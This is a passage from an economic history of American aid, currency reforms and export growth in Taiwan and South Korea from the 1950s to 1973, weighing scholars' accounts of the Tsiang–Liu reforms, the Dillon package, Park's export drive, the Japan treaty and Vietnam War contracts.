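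The slowdown suggests that the economy depended heavily on aid, but the cut was probably not the only cause. South Korea had repaired much of the war damage by 1957, and growth usually slows once the easiest repairs are done. Growth was also lowest in 1960, when aid had risen slightly but political turmoil brought down the government.

American officials hoped that pressure would persuade Rhee to devalue and promote exports. Instead, he turned to political repression. The loss of aid made reform more urgent for the country, but thorough reform remained risky for Rhee because it would have deprived him of dollars from the advances and of the favours that held his supporters together. After blatant rigging of the March 1960 election, mass student protests forced him from office, and his successors devalued the won in 1961.

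### Whether the 1950s were wasted

Industry grew rapidly in the 1950s, although the economy as a whole grew slowly. According to Woo's figures, cited by Gray, industry grew by 10% a year, compared with 2.5% for farming and other primary production. Much of the new output replaced imports or met demand that importers had been unable to satisfy. In the early 1950s, for example, South Korea imported cement. The UN reconstruction agency, funded largely by the United States, put $9.3 million into cement production, including a new works at Mungyong. Korean plants were replacing imports by the end of the decade, and in the 1960s the country exported cement.

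Aid also restored the transport system. Railways received nearly 37% of the project aid that American agencies provided between 1953 and 1959. By the end of the decade, railways, roads and harbours were almost back to their prewar condition, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America. Electricity remained scarce, partly because Rhee expected to govern a united Korea and was reluctant to duplicate the North's power stations.

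Schooling also improved, although it received only about $30 million, or 1.5% of the aid. The war had put almost 70% of the country's classrooms out of use, but by the late 1950s primary education was universal. About half of American education aid went to universities, particularly Seoul National University, where the University of Minnesota ran programmes in agriculture, engineering and medicine. Because direct aid to schools was so small, South Koreans probably paid for most of the expansion themselves, though counterpart funds helped support the government's budget.

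Because most of the aid came as grants, it also left South Korea with little foreign debt, which Krueger saw as an advantage for the export drive of the 1960s.

Steinberg accepts that aid created some of the conditions for later growth, including spare industrial capacity and trained people. He considers it essential to the survival of the state, but "poorly used and unimaginatively planned". He objects to calling it a success merely because a later government made good use of what it left behind. Mason and colleagues also concluded that the decade had laid a productive base, but that using it effectively required a new regime, new policies and a new relationship between government and business. On both accounts, aid was necessary for the later growth but could not have produced it alone.

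Aid also did some harm. Steinberg cites Krueger and the economist Vernon Ruttan for the view that it kept bad policies going longer than necessary. Cheap American grain held down the prices farmers received, and rice production was 13% lower in 1956 than in 1949. K-Developedia also lists small farms and poor access to credit and fertiliser as causes, and the war took place between those two years.

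### How much growth the aid bought

The economist David Cole estimated that aid contributed as much as 1.5 percentage points to South Korea's growth, or about a third of the total. Under the simple growth model used for Taiwan, aid would account for 75% of South Korea's growth, or between 3 and 3.75 points, because it paid for 75% of investment.

The model's figure is probably too high, since a comparison with Taiwan suggests that aid replaced some saving. Krueger's figures for South Korea from 1953 to 1957 put aid at around 10% of output and imply investment of about 13%. In Taiwan between 1951 and 1965, aid was 6.5% of output and investment 18.6%. Relative to output, South Korea therefore received about 50% more aid than Taiwan but invested nearly a third less. Investment seems to have been about equally productive in the two countries. South Korea needed roughly $2.60 of investment to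 raise yearly output by a dollar, compared with $2.40 in Taiwan, although repairing war damage probably made South Korean investment look unusually productive.

The two countries differed more in how much they invested beyond what aid could pay for, which was about 3% of output in South Korea and 12% in Taiwan. South Korea was poorer and had just been through a devastating war, so its people could save less. But government policy also discouraged saving. Irwin notes that officials held interest rates below inflation, so bank deposits lost value. The government itself spent more than it raised at home, by 1.7% to 3% of output each year. It could have taxed more and let interest rates rise, but aid made both less urgent.

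## The turn to exports in Taiwan, 1958–1960, and South Korea, 1960–1965

Taiwan and South Korea both spent most of the 1950s with overvalued currencies and relied on American aid to cover the resulting shortage of dollars. Taiwan dismantled this system between 1958 and 1960. South Korea did so in 1961, partly restored it in 1963, and abandoned it again from 1964. Exports then grew very fast in both countries. South Korea's rose from 0.7% of output in 1959 to nearly 10% a decade later, according to Irwin. American officials had long wanted such reforms, but so had a few Chinese and Korean economists, and scholars disagree about who was responsible for them.

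### How Taiwan rationed dollars

Exporters in Taiwan had to sell every dollar they earned to the central bank at the official rate. A government commission drew up an import budget each quarter, adjusted it every few weeks as reserves rose or fell, and issued licences to buy dollars. In his study of Taiwan, Irwin reports that 2,226 firms were filing 3,729 applications a week at the end of 1953. The commission could grant only 7% of the money they asked for.

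Importers with licences could resell cotton yarn at a premium of 33%, wheat flour at 48% and woollen clothing at 350%. Some manufacturers expanded factories they could not fully use just to claim more dollars. The government also kept new firms out of industries that needed many imported materials, which shielded existing firms from local as well as foreign competitors.

Officials avoided devaluing because they feared that more expensive imports would push up inflation, and they doubted that a cheaper currency would increase exports. Sugar and rice made up about two-thirds of exports, and Taiwan sold them under international quotas or in quantities negotiated with Japan, so a lower price would not have brought in more orders.

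### The Tsiang–Liu proposal

The alternative came from S. C. Tsiang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) who had studied under Friedrich Hayek in London. In 1952, on home leave, he met K. Y. Yin, an electrical engineer who helped run Taiwan's state enterprises. Yin thought Tsiang was a theorist with no sense of practical problems, and Tsiang thought Yin was a bureaucrat with no economic framework. Tsiang gave Yin a short book by the British economist James Meade, which argued that a government could guide an economy while leaving most prices to the market. It was supposedly the first economics book Yin had read, and it impressed him. In 1954, as minister of economic affairs, Yin invited Tsiang and another IMF economist, T. C. Liu, to spend the summer in Taiwan.

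In two reports that autumn, Tsiang and Liu proposed scrapping the import licences, export subsidies and multiple exchange rates and letting supply and demand set a single price for the dollar. Officials worried that exporters would then move their dollars abroad, so Tsiang and Liu suggested a transitional system of certificates. Suppose a shirtmaker earns $1,000. He surrenders the dollars to the central bank, which pays him NT$25,000 at an official rate of 25 and gives him a certificate for $1,000. He can sell the certificate to any importer, who needs it to buy dollars. If certificates trade at NT$11 per dollar, he receives another NT$11,000, for a total of NT$36 per dollar. The importer can use the certificate only to bring in goods.

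They also answered the fear of inflation. If an importer pays NT$25 for a dollar's worth of yarn and sells it for NT$33, the shop price already reflects the scarcity of dollars. Raising the price of a dollar to NT$33 would take away his extra profit, but buyers would not have to pay more, provided the government also lifted the import controls.

Tsiang and Liu accepted that sugar and rice exports would respond little. They expected new products to respond, and thought a uniform exchange rate would show which ones Taiwan could sell abroad. The existing subsidies obscured this, since the government paid the most to exporters with the highest costs.

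### Yin's fight for the reform

P. Y. Hsu, the finance minister and chairman of the commission that allocated foreign exchange, was not persuaded, so Yin could make only small changes. In 1955 his colleague K. T. Li won exporters a refund of the customs duty on imported raw materials, although the chairman of the Bank of Taiwan asked whether Li meant to turn the island into Lancashire, the old centre of the British cotton industry. That July a corruption accusation forced Yin to resign. He cleared his name but stayed out of government for two years, and policy hardly changed in his absence.

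Yin returned in August 1957. By then, the American Congress had begun to cut aid to both Taiwan and South Korea. President Chiang Kai-shek set up a committee on the dollar shortage under his vice president, Chen Cheng. Yin argued for the 1954 proposal, while Hsu wanted to keep the controls and doubted that the United States would cut its support by much.

The committee was deadlocked until February 1958, when C. K. Yen, the head of the Council on US Aid, returned from the United States. He confirmed that aid would fall and that American officials favoured reform. Yen sided with Yin and won over Chen, who persuaded Chiang. Hsu resigned in March, and Yin took over his commission, intending to abolish it.

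In April 1958 the government reduced five exchange rates to two and introduced tradable certificates. It devalued from NT$25 to NT$36 per dollar that November, merged the remaining rates in August 1959 and ended the quarterly import budget the next month. It devalued again in July 1960, to NT$40.

Exports rose by 50% in 1959. Cotton textile exports grew from $2 million in 1957 to $29 million in 1962, while the share of sugar and rice in exports fell from 74% to 23%. Inflation did not accelerate. These results are close to what Tsiang and Liu had predicted, and the timing also fits, with the surge following the reform. But the government also gave exporters cheap loans and tax refunds, so the exchange rate cannot explain all of the growth.

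Exporters could buy foreign materials free of duty, but the reform did not open Taiwan to imports generally. In the late 1960s only about 40% of import categories were free of controls, much the same as before 1958.

Economists also disagree about whether the reform could have worked earlier. Ching-yuan Lin argued that the protected mills of the 1950s had to come first. Wu thinks that adopting the same policies earlier would have brought fast growth earlier. If Wu is right, the aid that let officials postpone the reform also delayed fast growth.

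### Economists' ideas or American persuasion

Irwin credits economists' ideas for Taiwan's turn to exports, largely by ruling out other explanations. Taiwan had no new rulers in 1958 and no acute economic crisis. Exporters were too weak to lobby for a devaluation, and the IMF was not making devaluation a condition of its loans. He says the United States played "little direct role". Its main offer, $20–30 million of extra aid for a programme of further reforms, came in December 1959, more than a year after the first devaluation.

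James Lee's *American Diplomacy and Export-Oriented Industrialization on Taiwan* (2020) gives American officials a larger part. Using archives from both countries, he argues that they changed how the Nationalists understood the place of economic growth in their grand strategy, which centred on the contest with the mainland. That won the reformers political support at the top. On his account, the Americans succeeded by persuading Nationalist leaders that reform served their own ends, rather than by making support conditional on reform, since a patron can hardly threaten to abandon a client it needs.

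The two accounts overlap, since even Irwin says that Yen's news from the United States broke the deadlock. They differ over what convinced Chen and Chiang, who could overrule Hsu. Irwin quotes one scholar who calls it a mystery how Chen persuaded Chiang.

Diaries and minutes from 1957 and early 1958 could help settle the matter. If Chen or Chiang first described growth as a weapon against the Communists soon after meeting American officials, that would favour Lee, whose sources include Chiang's presidential papers and Chen's diaries. If they instead repeated the arguments about prices and licences that Yin had taken from Tsiang, that would support Irwin's account. American records from the same months should show whether officials recommended anything like the certificate system or only urged the Nationalists to pay more attention to the economy. It is also possible that neither argument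 mattered much to Chiang, and that he acted because he expected to have fewer dollars.

On Irwin's evidence, ideas explain the content of the reform better than its timing. The certificates and the single rate came from the 1954 reports, but Yin couldn't get the second report adopted in the eight months he remained a minister after it. By early 1958 the prospect of losing aid had made Hsu's position harder to defend. Irwin mentions the coming aid cuts but does not count them among the main causes, so his process of elimination looks less complete than he suggests.

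### The Dillon package

In South Korea, the United States tied aid to economic reform. After Syngman Rhee fell in April 1960, an election brought in a government under Chang Myŏn. On 25 October the American under secretary of state, Douglas Dillon, wrote to Chang offering $35 million if he devalued the currency and raised transport and electricity charges, among other conditions, by 1 March 1961. Of the total, $20 million was to cushion the devaluation, $10 million was to hold down food prices by buying American farm goods, and $5 million was for defence.

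The table lists the changes in the official exchange rate from then until 1965, starting with the one made shortly before Rhee fell.

| Date | Won per dollar | How the change came about |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 65 | The American embassy had already begun using this rate |
| January 1961 | 100 | The Dillon package required a devaluation |
| February 1961 | 130 | Chang's government devalued again as part of a wider reform |
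| May 1964 | About 255 | The United States withheld aid and food, then offered more |
| March 1965 | Floating; about 271 from August | South Korea carried out a promise made in 1964 |

The Americans may have caused less of this than Dillon's letter suggests. Irwin presents both devaluations of early 1961 as the government's response to the package, but Yoo (2017), in *Korea's Rapid Export Expansion in the 1960s*, says the government made the second, in February, on its own initiative. For years Chang's party had attacked the official exchange rate as a "disguised subsidy" to Rhee's friends and promised to end the practice. Yoo concludes that the February reform, which also replaced the various exchange rates with one, was above all a measure against corruption. Dillon was therefore paying for something the new government already wanted to do. His money may still have mattered, because devaluation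 was painful and the government was weak.

Prices rose by 15% in the first two months of 1961, and factories that relied on cheap imported materials cut production. Protesters soon returned to the streets. On 16 May, General Park Chung-hee overthrew the government.

### Whether the export surge began in 1961

Most accounts connect South Korea's export boom with the policies of 1964 and 1965. Yoo dates it to 1961, when manufacturers began to export goods that South Korea had hardly sold abroad before. Footwear, travel goods and clothing came first, followed by umbrellas, artificial flowers and synthetic fabrics in 1962 and by wigs and woollen fabrics in 1963. These products all needed a lot of labour and little capital. Clothing exports grew from $2,000 in 1961 to $213.6 million in 1970, and by then the new products made up 42% of all exports.

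Higher profits for exporters do not explain the timing of South Korea's turn to exports. Established exporters had long sold their dollars to importers at special rates, which averaged 128 to 142 won per dollar in 1960. The new official rate of 130 won was worth about the same to them, and after inflation their earnings per dollar of exports fell in 1961.

Yoo argues that the reform gave information to people who had never exported. Before 1961, a shoemaker who wanted to compare his costs with foreign prices had to know which exchange rate would apply to him. There was an official rate, separate auction rates for aid dollars and government dollars, and other rates that depended on where an exporter had earned his money. After the reform, he could multiply the foreign price by 130 and see whether the result covered his costs.

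He concedes that he lacks direct evidence. It would have to come from exporters who remembered noticing the opportunity only after the reform, and few could testify more than fifty years later. His circumstantial evidence is that all eight new products appeared in 1961 or later.

This account has some difficulties. The new products made up only 0.09% of exports in 1961, or less than $40,000, so their enormous growth rates partly reflect a tiny starting point. Total exports grew faster in 1960, before the reform, than in 1961, rising from $19.8 million in 1959 to $32.8 million in 1960 and $40.9 million in 1961. By 1963 South Korea again had several exchange rates, yet exports reached $87 million that year. Firms would still have known the foreign buyers they had already found, but a single exchange rate was evidently not essential to keep exports growing.

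Yoo argues more convincingly that exports grew before the government adopted a policy of promoting them. Park's first five-year plan, published in 1961, projected that food and raw materials would supply about two-thirds of exports in 1966. The revised plan of February 1964 raised the projected share of the main groups of light manufactures from 16% to 38%, because firms were already selling so much more of them. Neither the American pressure of 1964 nor the export drive that followed can have started the boom. If American pressure did help to start it, Yoo's dating implies that it did so through Dillon's package, though he says the government at which the package was aimed never imagined such an outcome.

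### Park's first plan and the steel mill

Park's officers regarded economic development as urgent, but they did not see exporting as the main way to achieve it. They resented American advice and wanted an economy that did not depend on it. The 1961 plan relied on import substitution in heavy industry, led by state investment.

American advisers objected to Park's plan because South Korea had plenty of unskilled workers and very little capital. They recommended better farming and simple, labour-intensive exports, though they did not foresee growth led by exports either. Because Park needed foreign money for his plan, they could block much of it. The United States refused to finance an integrated steel mill and blocked a possible West German loan for it, and the government gave up the project. In June 1962 Park froze all bank deposits, hoping to direct idle savings into state investments. The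 Americans withheld aid until he released the deposits, which he soon did.

Whether the veto helped South Korea depends on how the mill would have turned out. It would have used a lot of scarce capital when the country could not pay for its food and fuel. But South Korea built heavy industry in the 1970s, so the Americans may have been right that it was too early for a mill but wrong about the country's eventual prospects.

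The government also overspent. Wholesale prices rose by nearly 30% in 1963, which left the won overvalued again at its fixed rate of 130. Imports climbed from $316 million in 1961 to $560 million in 1963. Foreign currency reserves fell by half, from $214 million in March 1962 to $107 million in September 1963, enough for about three months of imports.

Park would not devalue, because people still remembered the unrest that followed the devaluations of 1961, so he rationed imports instead. *Two Liberalization Episodes and Their Short-Term Consequences, 1961 to 1966* (Frank, Kim and Westphal, 1975) shows that the number of goods importers could bring in without prior approval fell from 1,377 in late 1962 to 109 a year later. The government also let exporters use their dollars for imports or sell the right to do so. By April 1964 that right was worth 65 won per dollar on top of the official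 rate of 130.

### Aid and food withheld, 1963–1964

The American ambassador, Samuel Berger, and the head of the aid mission, James Killen, set out to use this weakness. Their first demand was political. In March 1963 Park announced a referendum on whether the military should stay in power, and Berger suspended aid. Within weeks Park withdrew the plan and agreed to an election, which he narrowly won in October.

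Killen meanwhile held back economic aid, including food, to make the government control its spending. The rice harvest of 1962 had been poor and the barley crop of spring 1963 failed, leaving the country close to famine, so the pressure fell on hungry Koreans as well as on the officials it was meant to influence. In April the government promised to raise taxes, restrain spending and eventually let the won float. Killen released the aid, but by July the government was breaking its promises, and he got permission to stop a $15 million payment.

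In January 1964 the American embassy told Washington that it was "forcing or trying persuade" the South Korean government to make several difficult decisions, including a devaluation. Negotiations began in March. The Americans wanted a rate of 285 or even 300 won to the dollar, followed by a floating currency, while the Koreans wanted a smaller devaluation and a new fixed rate. At the end of the month Berger and Killen held up another instalment of aid, and they offered $30 million and 250,000 tons of wheat if South Korea agreed to devalue and float. The government accepted in late April. On 3 May the official rate went from 130 to about 255, a somewhat smaller devaluation than the Americans had wanted.

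Exporters gained less than this near-doubling suggests. According to Frank and colleagues, exporters could sell import rights on all their earnings, so they had already been getting about 195 won per dollar. In that case the new rate gave them about 30% more. Irwin says that by late 1963 exporters could keep only 20–25% of their dollars for this purpose, which would put the gain at around 75%.

Without American pressure, Park might have delayed longer, but probably not indefinitely. South Korea's reserves had fallen by $107 million in eighteen months. At that rate they would have run out by about March 1965, although the withheld aid had caused part of the decline. Park could have kept cutting imports, but factories needed imported materials and the population needed grain.

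### The export drive and Park's reasons for it

The devaluation and the talks on restoring relations with Japan were both very unpopular. With protesters in the streets, Park reshuffled his cabinet. On 9 May he offered control of economic policy to Chang Ki-Young, a newspaper executive nicknamed "The Bulldozer" who had been deputy governor of the central bank. Chang asked for a night to think, then telephoned Kim Chung-Yum, an economist and former vice minister of finance, and asked him for a memorandum by six the next morning. Kim recommended promoting exports and freeing markets, along the lines of an IMF report from the previous October that ministers had been afraid to act on. Chang made Park promise not to retreat when businesses complained.

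The new team made Kim deputy commerce minister, under a minister who wanted exports to come first. Officials counted each month's export sales on abacuses. Exports for the year passed $100 million on 30 November 1964, and Park wept when the minister told him the next day. On 31 December they reached a higher target of $120 million, which had seemed out of reach. From February 1965 until his death in 1979, Park chaired a monthly meeting where companies described their problems with exporting and officials were expected to solve them.

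Exporters could also borrow at 6.5% when the ordinary rate was 16.5%. They could import more materials than they needed, free of duty, and sell the surplus at home for a profit. After the currency floated in March 1965, any firm could buy dollars at the market rate, so licences to buy dollars no longer made their holders rich. Exports rose to $175 million that year.

Economists disagree about how much the exchange rate contributed to this. Amsden, who stressed subsidies and government coercion, dismissed the liberalisation as a footnote to South Korea's growth. She argued that the price of the dollar, within a "reasonable range", made no difference to exports. Larry Westphal, who was sympathetic to industrial policy, replied that nothing he knew about the country supported this. He ranked the exchange rate as the most important incentive, followed by exporters' freedom to import materials.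 Amsden's "reasonable range" also excludes the periods of severe overvaluation that the two reforms ended.

Park had explained his own motive in a book for the 1963 election campaign, *The Country, the Revolution and I*. He wrote that South Korea was independent only in name, because half of the government's budget came from the United States. He asked, "What would we do if U.S. aid were cut off tomorrow?" and answered that the government would have to close down at once. By self-sufficiency he meant that the country should earn enough abroad to pay for what it had to import.

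The steel mill and the export drive thus had the same goal. American officials had blocked the first by refusing to pay for it. By making Park hold an election, they had also shown him how much they could force a government that depended on aid to do. Irwin argues that Park never wanted to be in that position again. American pressure had this effect, though Berger and Killen had not intended it.

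### Why threats worked on Park but not on Rhee

For years Rhee had resisted American pressure to devalue, partly because the United States could hardly abandon a frontline state. Under Park, American officials found a threat they could carry out. In June 1961 a task force reporting to the US National Security Council recommended separating development aid from the support that South Korea needed to keep going, so that officials could release the development aid in instalments and hold one back if South Korea broke an agreement. Losing $15 million hurt Park without bringing down the state. Withholding food was far more dangerous, but Killen could reverse it quickly.

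Park could also recover the money by giving way. Rhee had no such option after the large aid cut of 1957. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation*, dated 21 September 1957, a Korean minister told Robertson, an American official, that Rhee was very worried about losing aid. Robertson answered that Congress had cut the whole programme by about 20% despite the administration's efforts, and that everyone would have to adjust. Rhee could not have reversed that vote by devaluing. In April 1964, Park knew what a devaluation would bring him, and he had already seen the Americans stop aid over the bank freeze and the referendum, then resume it when he yielded.

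Even with Rhee, the Americans did better when their demand was specific. In 1955 the two governments agreed to adjust the exchange rate if prices in Seoul moved by more than 25%. In January 1960 the embassy unilaterally moved to a rate of 65 won to the dollar, matching the 30% rise in prices since 1955.

Rhee and Park also stood to lose different things. Rhee would have lost dollars and a means of rewarding his supporters if he had devalued. Park faced angry businessmen and newspapers when he devalued, but exports offered him the way out of dependence he had campaigned for. He was also bargaining after two bad harvests and with half his reserves gone.

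American threats worked best when Killen wanted a single, visible act, such as the devaluation of 3 May 1964. But South Korea kept its April 1963 promise to control spending for only about three months, and it floated its exchange rate almost a year after agreeing to do so. Policies that needed daily effort depended on officials who believed in them, and after May 1964 Park had such officials in place. Killen left that August. His successor, Joel Bernstein, offered extra aid for reforms he approved of instead of withholding aid until they happened.

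American influence declined as exports grew and South Korea found it easier to borrow abroad. In 1966 the aid agency brought in Ronald McKinnon, an economist at Stanford University, who proposed a uniform 20% tariff on most imports. Korean manufacturers and farmers objected, and exporters did not press for the change because they already imported their materials duty-free. The government lowered tariffs only slightly.

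## South Korea's settlement with Japan and its Vietnam War contracts, 1965–1973

In 1965 South Korea gained two sources of dollars. Japan began paying to settle claims from colonial rule, and the United States began paying for Korean soldiers to fight in Vietnam. In return, South Korea gave up further claims against Japan and sent more than 300,000 men to the war. The National Assembly approved the first combat division on 13 August 1965 and the treaty with Japan the next day. Opposition members stayed away from both votes.

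### The treaty with Japan

American officials had long wanted South Korea and Japan to trade, because Japan had lost its markets in China and, as it recovered, could take over part of the cost of supporting South Korea. Gray describes how Rhee refused to restore economic ties and how Washington used aid to draw South Korea back towards Japan. President Park was more willing, since he needed foreign money for projects that the Americans would not finance. In November 1962 his intelligence chief, Kim Jong-pil, and the Japanese foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, privately agreed on the main sums. American pressure therefore probably hastened a settlement that Park already wanted.

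The two governments signed the treaty in June 1965. Japan promised $300 million in grants and $200 million in cheap government loans over ten years, along with at least $300 million in commercial credit. The grants and government loans together equalled almost three years of South Korean exports at the 1965 level, but averaged less than 2% of the country's 1964 output per year.

Many Koreans thought President Park had settled their claims for too little money. Japan called the money economic cooperation rather than compensation, yet the agreement declared all claims settled "completely and finally". In June 1964 protests against the talks grew so large that Park imposed martial law in Seoul. His government later spent nearly all the money on development. In the mid-1970s it paid 300,000 won, about $620, to each of roughly 8,500 families whose relatives had died as wartime conscripts.

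The settlement gave South Korea a second source of capital, which made American refusals easier to get around. Almost a quarter of the grants and government loans, about $120 million, went to a steelworks at Pohang. The Americans had blocked an earlier steel project in 1962, and in 1969 a Western consortium failed to raise money for this one because the World Bank doubted it would be profitable. Japan then agreed to let South Korea use settlement funds, and Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology. The works began production in 1973.

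The treaty also made ordinary Japanese lending possible. *The Vietnam War and the 'Miracle of East Asia'* (Keunho Park, 2003) counts $4.09 billion of foreign capital entering South Korea from 1966 to 1972, including $1.97 billion from the United States and $1.09 billion from Japan. If Japan paid its grants and government loans in equal annual amounts, they account for only about $350 million of the Japanese total.

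Frank, Kim and Westphal (1975), in *An Overview*, estimate how much such money contributed to growth. Foreign savings, the part of investment that foreigners financed, averaged about 10% of output from 1960. They attribute about four percentage points of a 10% growth rate to these savings, using the same kind of growth model as the estimates of aid to Taiwan. Their estimate is open to the same objections.

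### The bargain over troops

In April 1964 the United States asked its allies to help South Vietnam in a campaign called "more flags". Thirteen countries sent only 584 soldiers between them. Taiwan was willing to send troops, but Washington turned it down for fear of giving China a reason to intervene. South Korea had also offered combat troops several times, and Washington refused them at first. South Korea sent a medical unit in September 1964 and 2,000 engineers in February 1965. After committing its own combat troops, Washington asked for Korean ones, and about 18,000 arrived in October 1965.

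South Korea kept between 45,000 and 50,000 soldiers in Vietnam from 1966 to 1971, more than any other foreign country except the United States. Keunho Park counts 312,853 who served there in all.

A CIA report he cites attributed South Korea's willingness to send troops partly to gratitude for American help in the Korean War and partly to the hope of profit. Japanese industry had recovered in the early 1950s by supplying American forces in Korea, and President Park's officials hoped the Vietnam War would do the same for South Korea. Matheny (2021), in *The Forgotten Ally*, objects to treating the Koreans as mercenaries and argues that their government had its own political and defence interests in the war. The government could have had all these motives at once.

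Rhee had obtained American money because Washington feared that his state would collapse, whereas President Park had troops for Vietnam, which the Americans needed and could hardly get elsewhere. Even so, the American ambassador, Winthrop Brown, reported that the Korean government's hard bargaining was partly a performance for its own public, because the government did not want to be seen as renting out an army.

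### The terms of the Brown Memorandum

In early 1966 the Americans asked for another division and a brigade. Brown set out what the United States would provide in return in a letter to the foreign minister dated 4 March, now known as the Brown Memorandum. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* contains the approved draft, which officials changed only slightly before Brown delivered it. The two sides had agreed that the deployment should not weaken South Korea's defences or impose a new economic burden, and that it should bring the country some net benefit.

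To protect South Korea's defences, the United States would equip and pay for the new units and train replacements for them at home. It also promised modern equipment for the rest of the army and machinery to make more ammunition in Korea. Soldiers in Vietnam would receive up to thirty times their normal pay, and the Americans would double the agreed payments for death and injury. They would also add enough won to the Korean budget to cover any remaining costs.

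The economic benefits were more varied:

- The United States suspended a programme under which South Korea was gradually taking over the cost of its military supplies, for as long as it kept at least two divisions in Vietnam. The Americans would buy many of those supplies from Korean firms.
- For selected goods that Korean firms could supply at competitive prices, the American military would buy only from them, without inviting other foreign bids.
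- The aid agency would buy goods for its projects in South Vietnam from Korean firms, which would compete only with American ones. South Korea had to spend these earnings in the United States.
- Korean contractors and skilled workers would get more opportunities in South Vietnam, as far as its government allowed.
- The aid agency would consider loans beyond the $150 million that Washington had promised in May 1965, and it offered another $15 million if South Korea kept its budget and prices under control.

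Washington rejected a 25% rise in soldiers' allowances and a further $6 million for modernising the army. It also avoided promising any total value of orders. Officials told Brown they were confident that American military purchases in Korea, which were not yet substantial, would become so. The South Korean government published a censored version of the letter and, by Keunho Park's account, kept the economic terms secret. It released a Korean text in January 2005, according to the Korea Times' *Washington Asked Late President to Beef Up Troops in Vietnam* (2005).

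American and Korean sources differ on how well Korean soldiers were paid. Brown's letter put their allowances at about four times the pay of South Vietnamese troops. Keunho Park's figures show that a Korean private received $51 a month, a South Vietnamese private $56, and an American private $235. The two sets of figures may cover different parts of a soldier's pay. By either account, a Korean soldier cost the United States much less than an American one.

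### Korean deaths and the killing of Vietnamese civilians

Keunho Park reports that 5,051 Korean soldiers died and 10,411 were wounded. A veterans' association counted another 74,230 harmed by defoliants such as Agent Orange, which American aircraft sprayed heavily over the areas where Koreans fought. South Korea's military governments suppressed discussion of these illnesses, and the law on compensation and treatment came only in 1993.

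South Korea's official history says its troops killed 41,462 enemies. Keunho Park cites an estimate that at least 9,000 of them were civilians. The evidence includes a Vietnamese report on war crimes, interviews that the magazine *Hankyoreh 21* held with survivors in five provinces, and testimony from Korean veterans. Much of this testimony dates from about thirty years after the events, so the total remains uncertain. The former Korean commander in Vietnam admitted that his troops had killed civilians but said it was unavoidable in guerrilla warfare. Park thinks many of the killings were probably systematic. In February 2023 a Seoul court ordered the government to compensate Nguyen Thi Thanh, who had survived a massacre at Phong Nhi in 1968, in the first such ruling.

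### What South Korea earned

The table gives Keunho Park's figures for earnings from the war between 1965 and 1972. He prints a total of $1.22 billion, but his separate amounts and percentages add up to $1.02 billion. They also imply that soldiers and workers sent home $368 million, not the $307 million he prints. The table uses the figures that are consistent with each other.

| Source of earnings | Millions of dollars | Share |
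|---|---|---|
| Money sent home by soldiers and civilian workers | 368 | 36% |
| Construction, transport and similar services | 287 | 28% |
| Goods, including military supplies | 283 | 28% |
| Insurance and other | 85 | 8% |
| Total | 1,022 | 100% |

These earnings peaked at 3.5% of national income in 1967. Barteska, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitics and Export Miracles*, use American records of contracts with Korean firms, which exclude soldiers' pay. They find a peak of $183 million in 1968, or 2.9% of output. That equaled about 40% of the exports Korean firms reported that year, although many of the contracts were for services. The records may also include some supplies for American bases in South Korea.

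Other estimates are much higher. The Asan Institute's *A Perspective on Korea’s Participation* gives about $1 billion in hard currency for 1965 to 1972, which is close to the corrected total, but it also gives a figure of $5 billion that includes increased American military aid. It reports that the war supplied 40% of foreign exchange earnings after the first two years, but another estimate is 19% for 1966 to 1969. Some scholars put the gains at 7–8% of output. In 1968 that would have been $440–500 million, about as much as the country's total exports, so they are probably counting more than war earnings. Adding American military aid, which averaged about $320 million a year from 1966 to 1970, would bring the total close to their figure.

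Military aid helped the economy, though it should be counted separately from export earnings. The aid almost doubled between the first and second halves of the 1960s. This allowed South Korea to cut defence from 33% of government spending in 1964 to 22% in 1969, even as tension with North Korea rose. The government put more of its own money into roads, power and industry.

The $283 million from goods overstates what South Korea gained, because its factories imported most of their materials. Korean workers made military uniforms and jungle boots mostly from Japanese materials. In South Korean exports generally, imported materials accounted for about 70% of the value of clothing and 60% of the value of footwear. If war goods were similar, South Korea kept roughly $85–115 million after paying foreign suppliers.

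### Hyundai and Hanjin

Hyundai's construction company, for example, used war contracts to build a larger business. Barteska and colleagues describe increasingly large jobs, from a highway in Thailand to dredging at Cam Ranh Bay in South Vietnam and then military bases on Guam. Keunho Park reports that the company made 2.8 billion won (about $9 million) in profit between 1966 and 1972, which the group used to enter car manufacturing and heavy industry. Hyundai's managers also learned to meet American specifications and move men and machines overseas. In 1976 Hyundai won a contract worth more than $900 million to build a harbour at Jubail in Saudi Arabia.

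Hyundai did not owe its existence to Vietnam War contracts, however. Military contracts supplied 77% of its profits from 1963 to 1966, a period that began before any Korean soldier went to Vietnam. Some of that work must have come from American forces elsewhere, most likely at their bases in South Korea.

Hanjin, a transport company, depended more directly on the war. It earned about $25 million a year moving military cargo, and from 1968 to 1971 it had the highest income of any company in South Korea. If it earned that much in each of those four years, those earnings were about a third of what South Korea made from construction and transport during the war. Hanjin bought the state airline, Korean Air Lines, in 1969.

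The South Korean government helped decide who got such opportunities. For contracts inside Korea, the American army was supposed to choose from sealed bids. But Korean employees in its procurement office leaked information to the government, which arranged for one firm to win by having the others bid too high. The Americans paid dollars to the central bank, which paid the firm in won. As under Rhee, officials helped favoured firms profit, but those firms now had to produce boots or buildings that the American army would accept.

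### How much war demand explains

Glassman and Choi (2014), in *The Chaebol and the US Military–Industrial Complex*, argue that American military purchases made possible the success of both the South Korean state and its large family-owned conglomerates, the chaebol. They think most accounts of the developmental state focus too narrowly on domestic events. The political scientist Richard Stubbs argues more broadly, in *War and Economic Development* (1999) and *Rethinking Asia's Economic Miracle* (2005), that the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the fear of further wars, shaped the region's growth by bringing in American money and strengthening its states.

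Barteska and colleagues test part of this argument by matching American contracts with Korean export directories. They compared how a firm's exports changed after it won its first contract with how exports changed at firms that had not won one. A winner's chance of exporting at least $100,000 rose by 46 percentage points, and its exports roughly tripled. Sales to countries other than the United States also rose, so the firms were doing more than filling American military orders.

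The winning firms might have been about to grow anyway. Barteska and colleagues checked this using export targets that each firm had agreed with the government a year earlier. Winners' exports jumped in the year of the contract, but their targets for that year had not risen, so neither the firms nor officials seem to have expected the jump. Usable targets exist only for 1970 to 1972, however. Firms may also have received cheap loans and other government help once they won, so Barteska and colleagues treat their result as the combined effect of the contract and any such help.

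Firms that won Vietnam War contracts exported $905 million in 1973. By the study's estimate, they would have exported about 69% less without the contracts, so the contracts accounted for about $620 million, or 20% of all South Korean exports that year. This is probably an upper estimate, because it assumes that the winners did not take workers, credit or customers from other Korean exporters.

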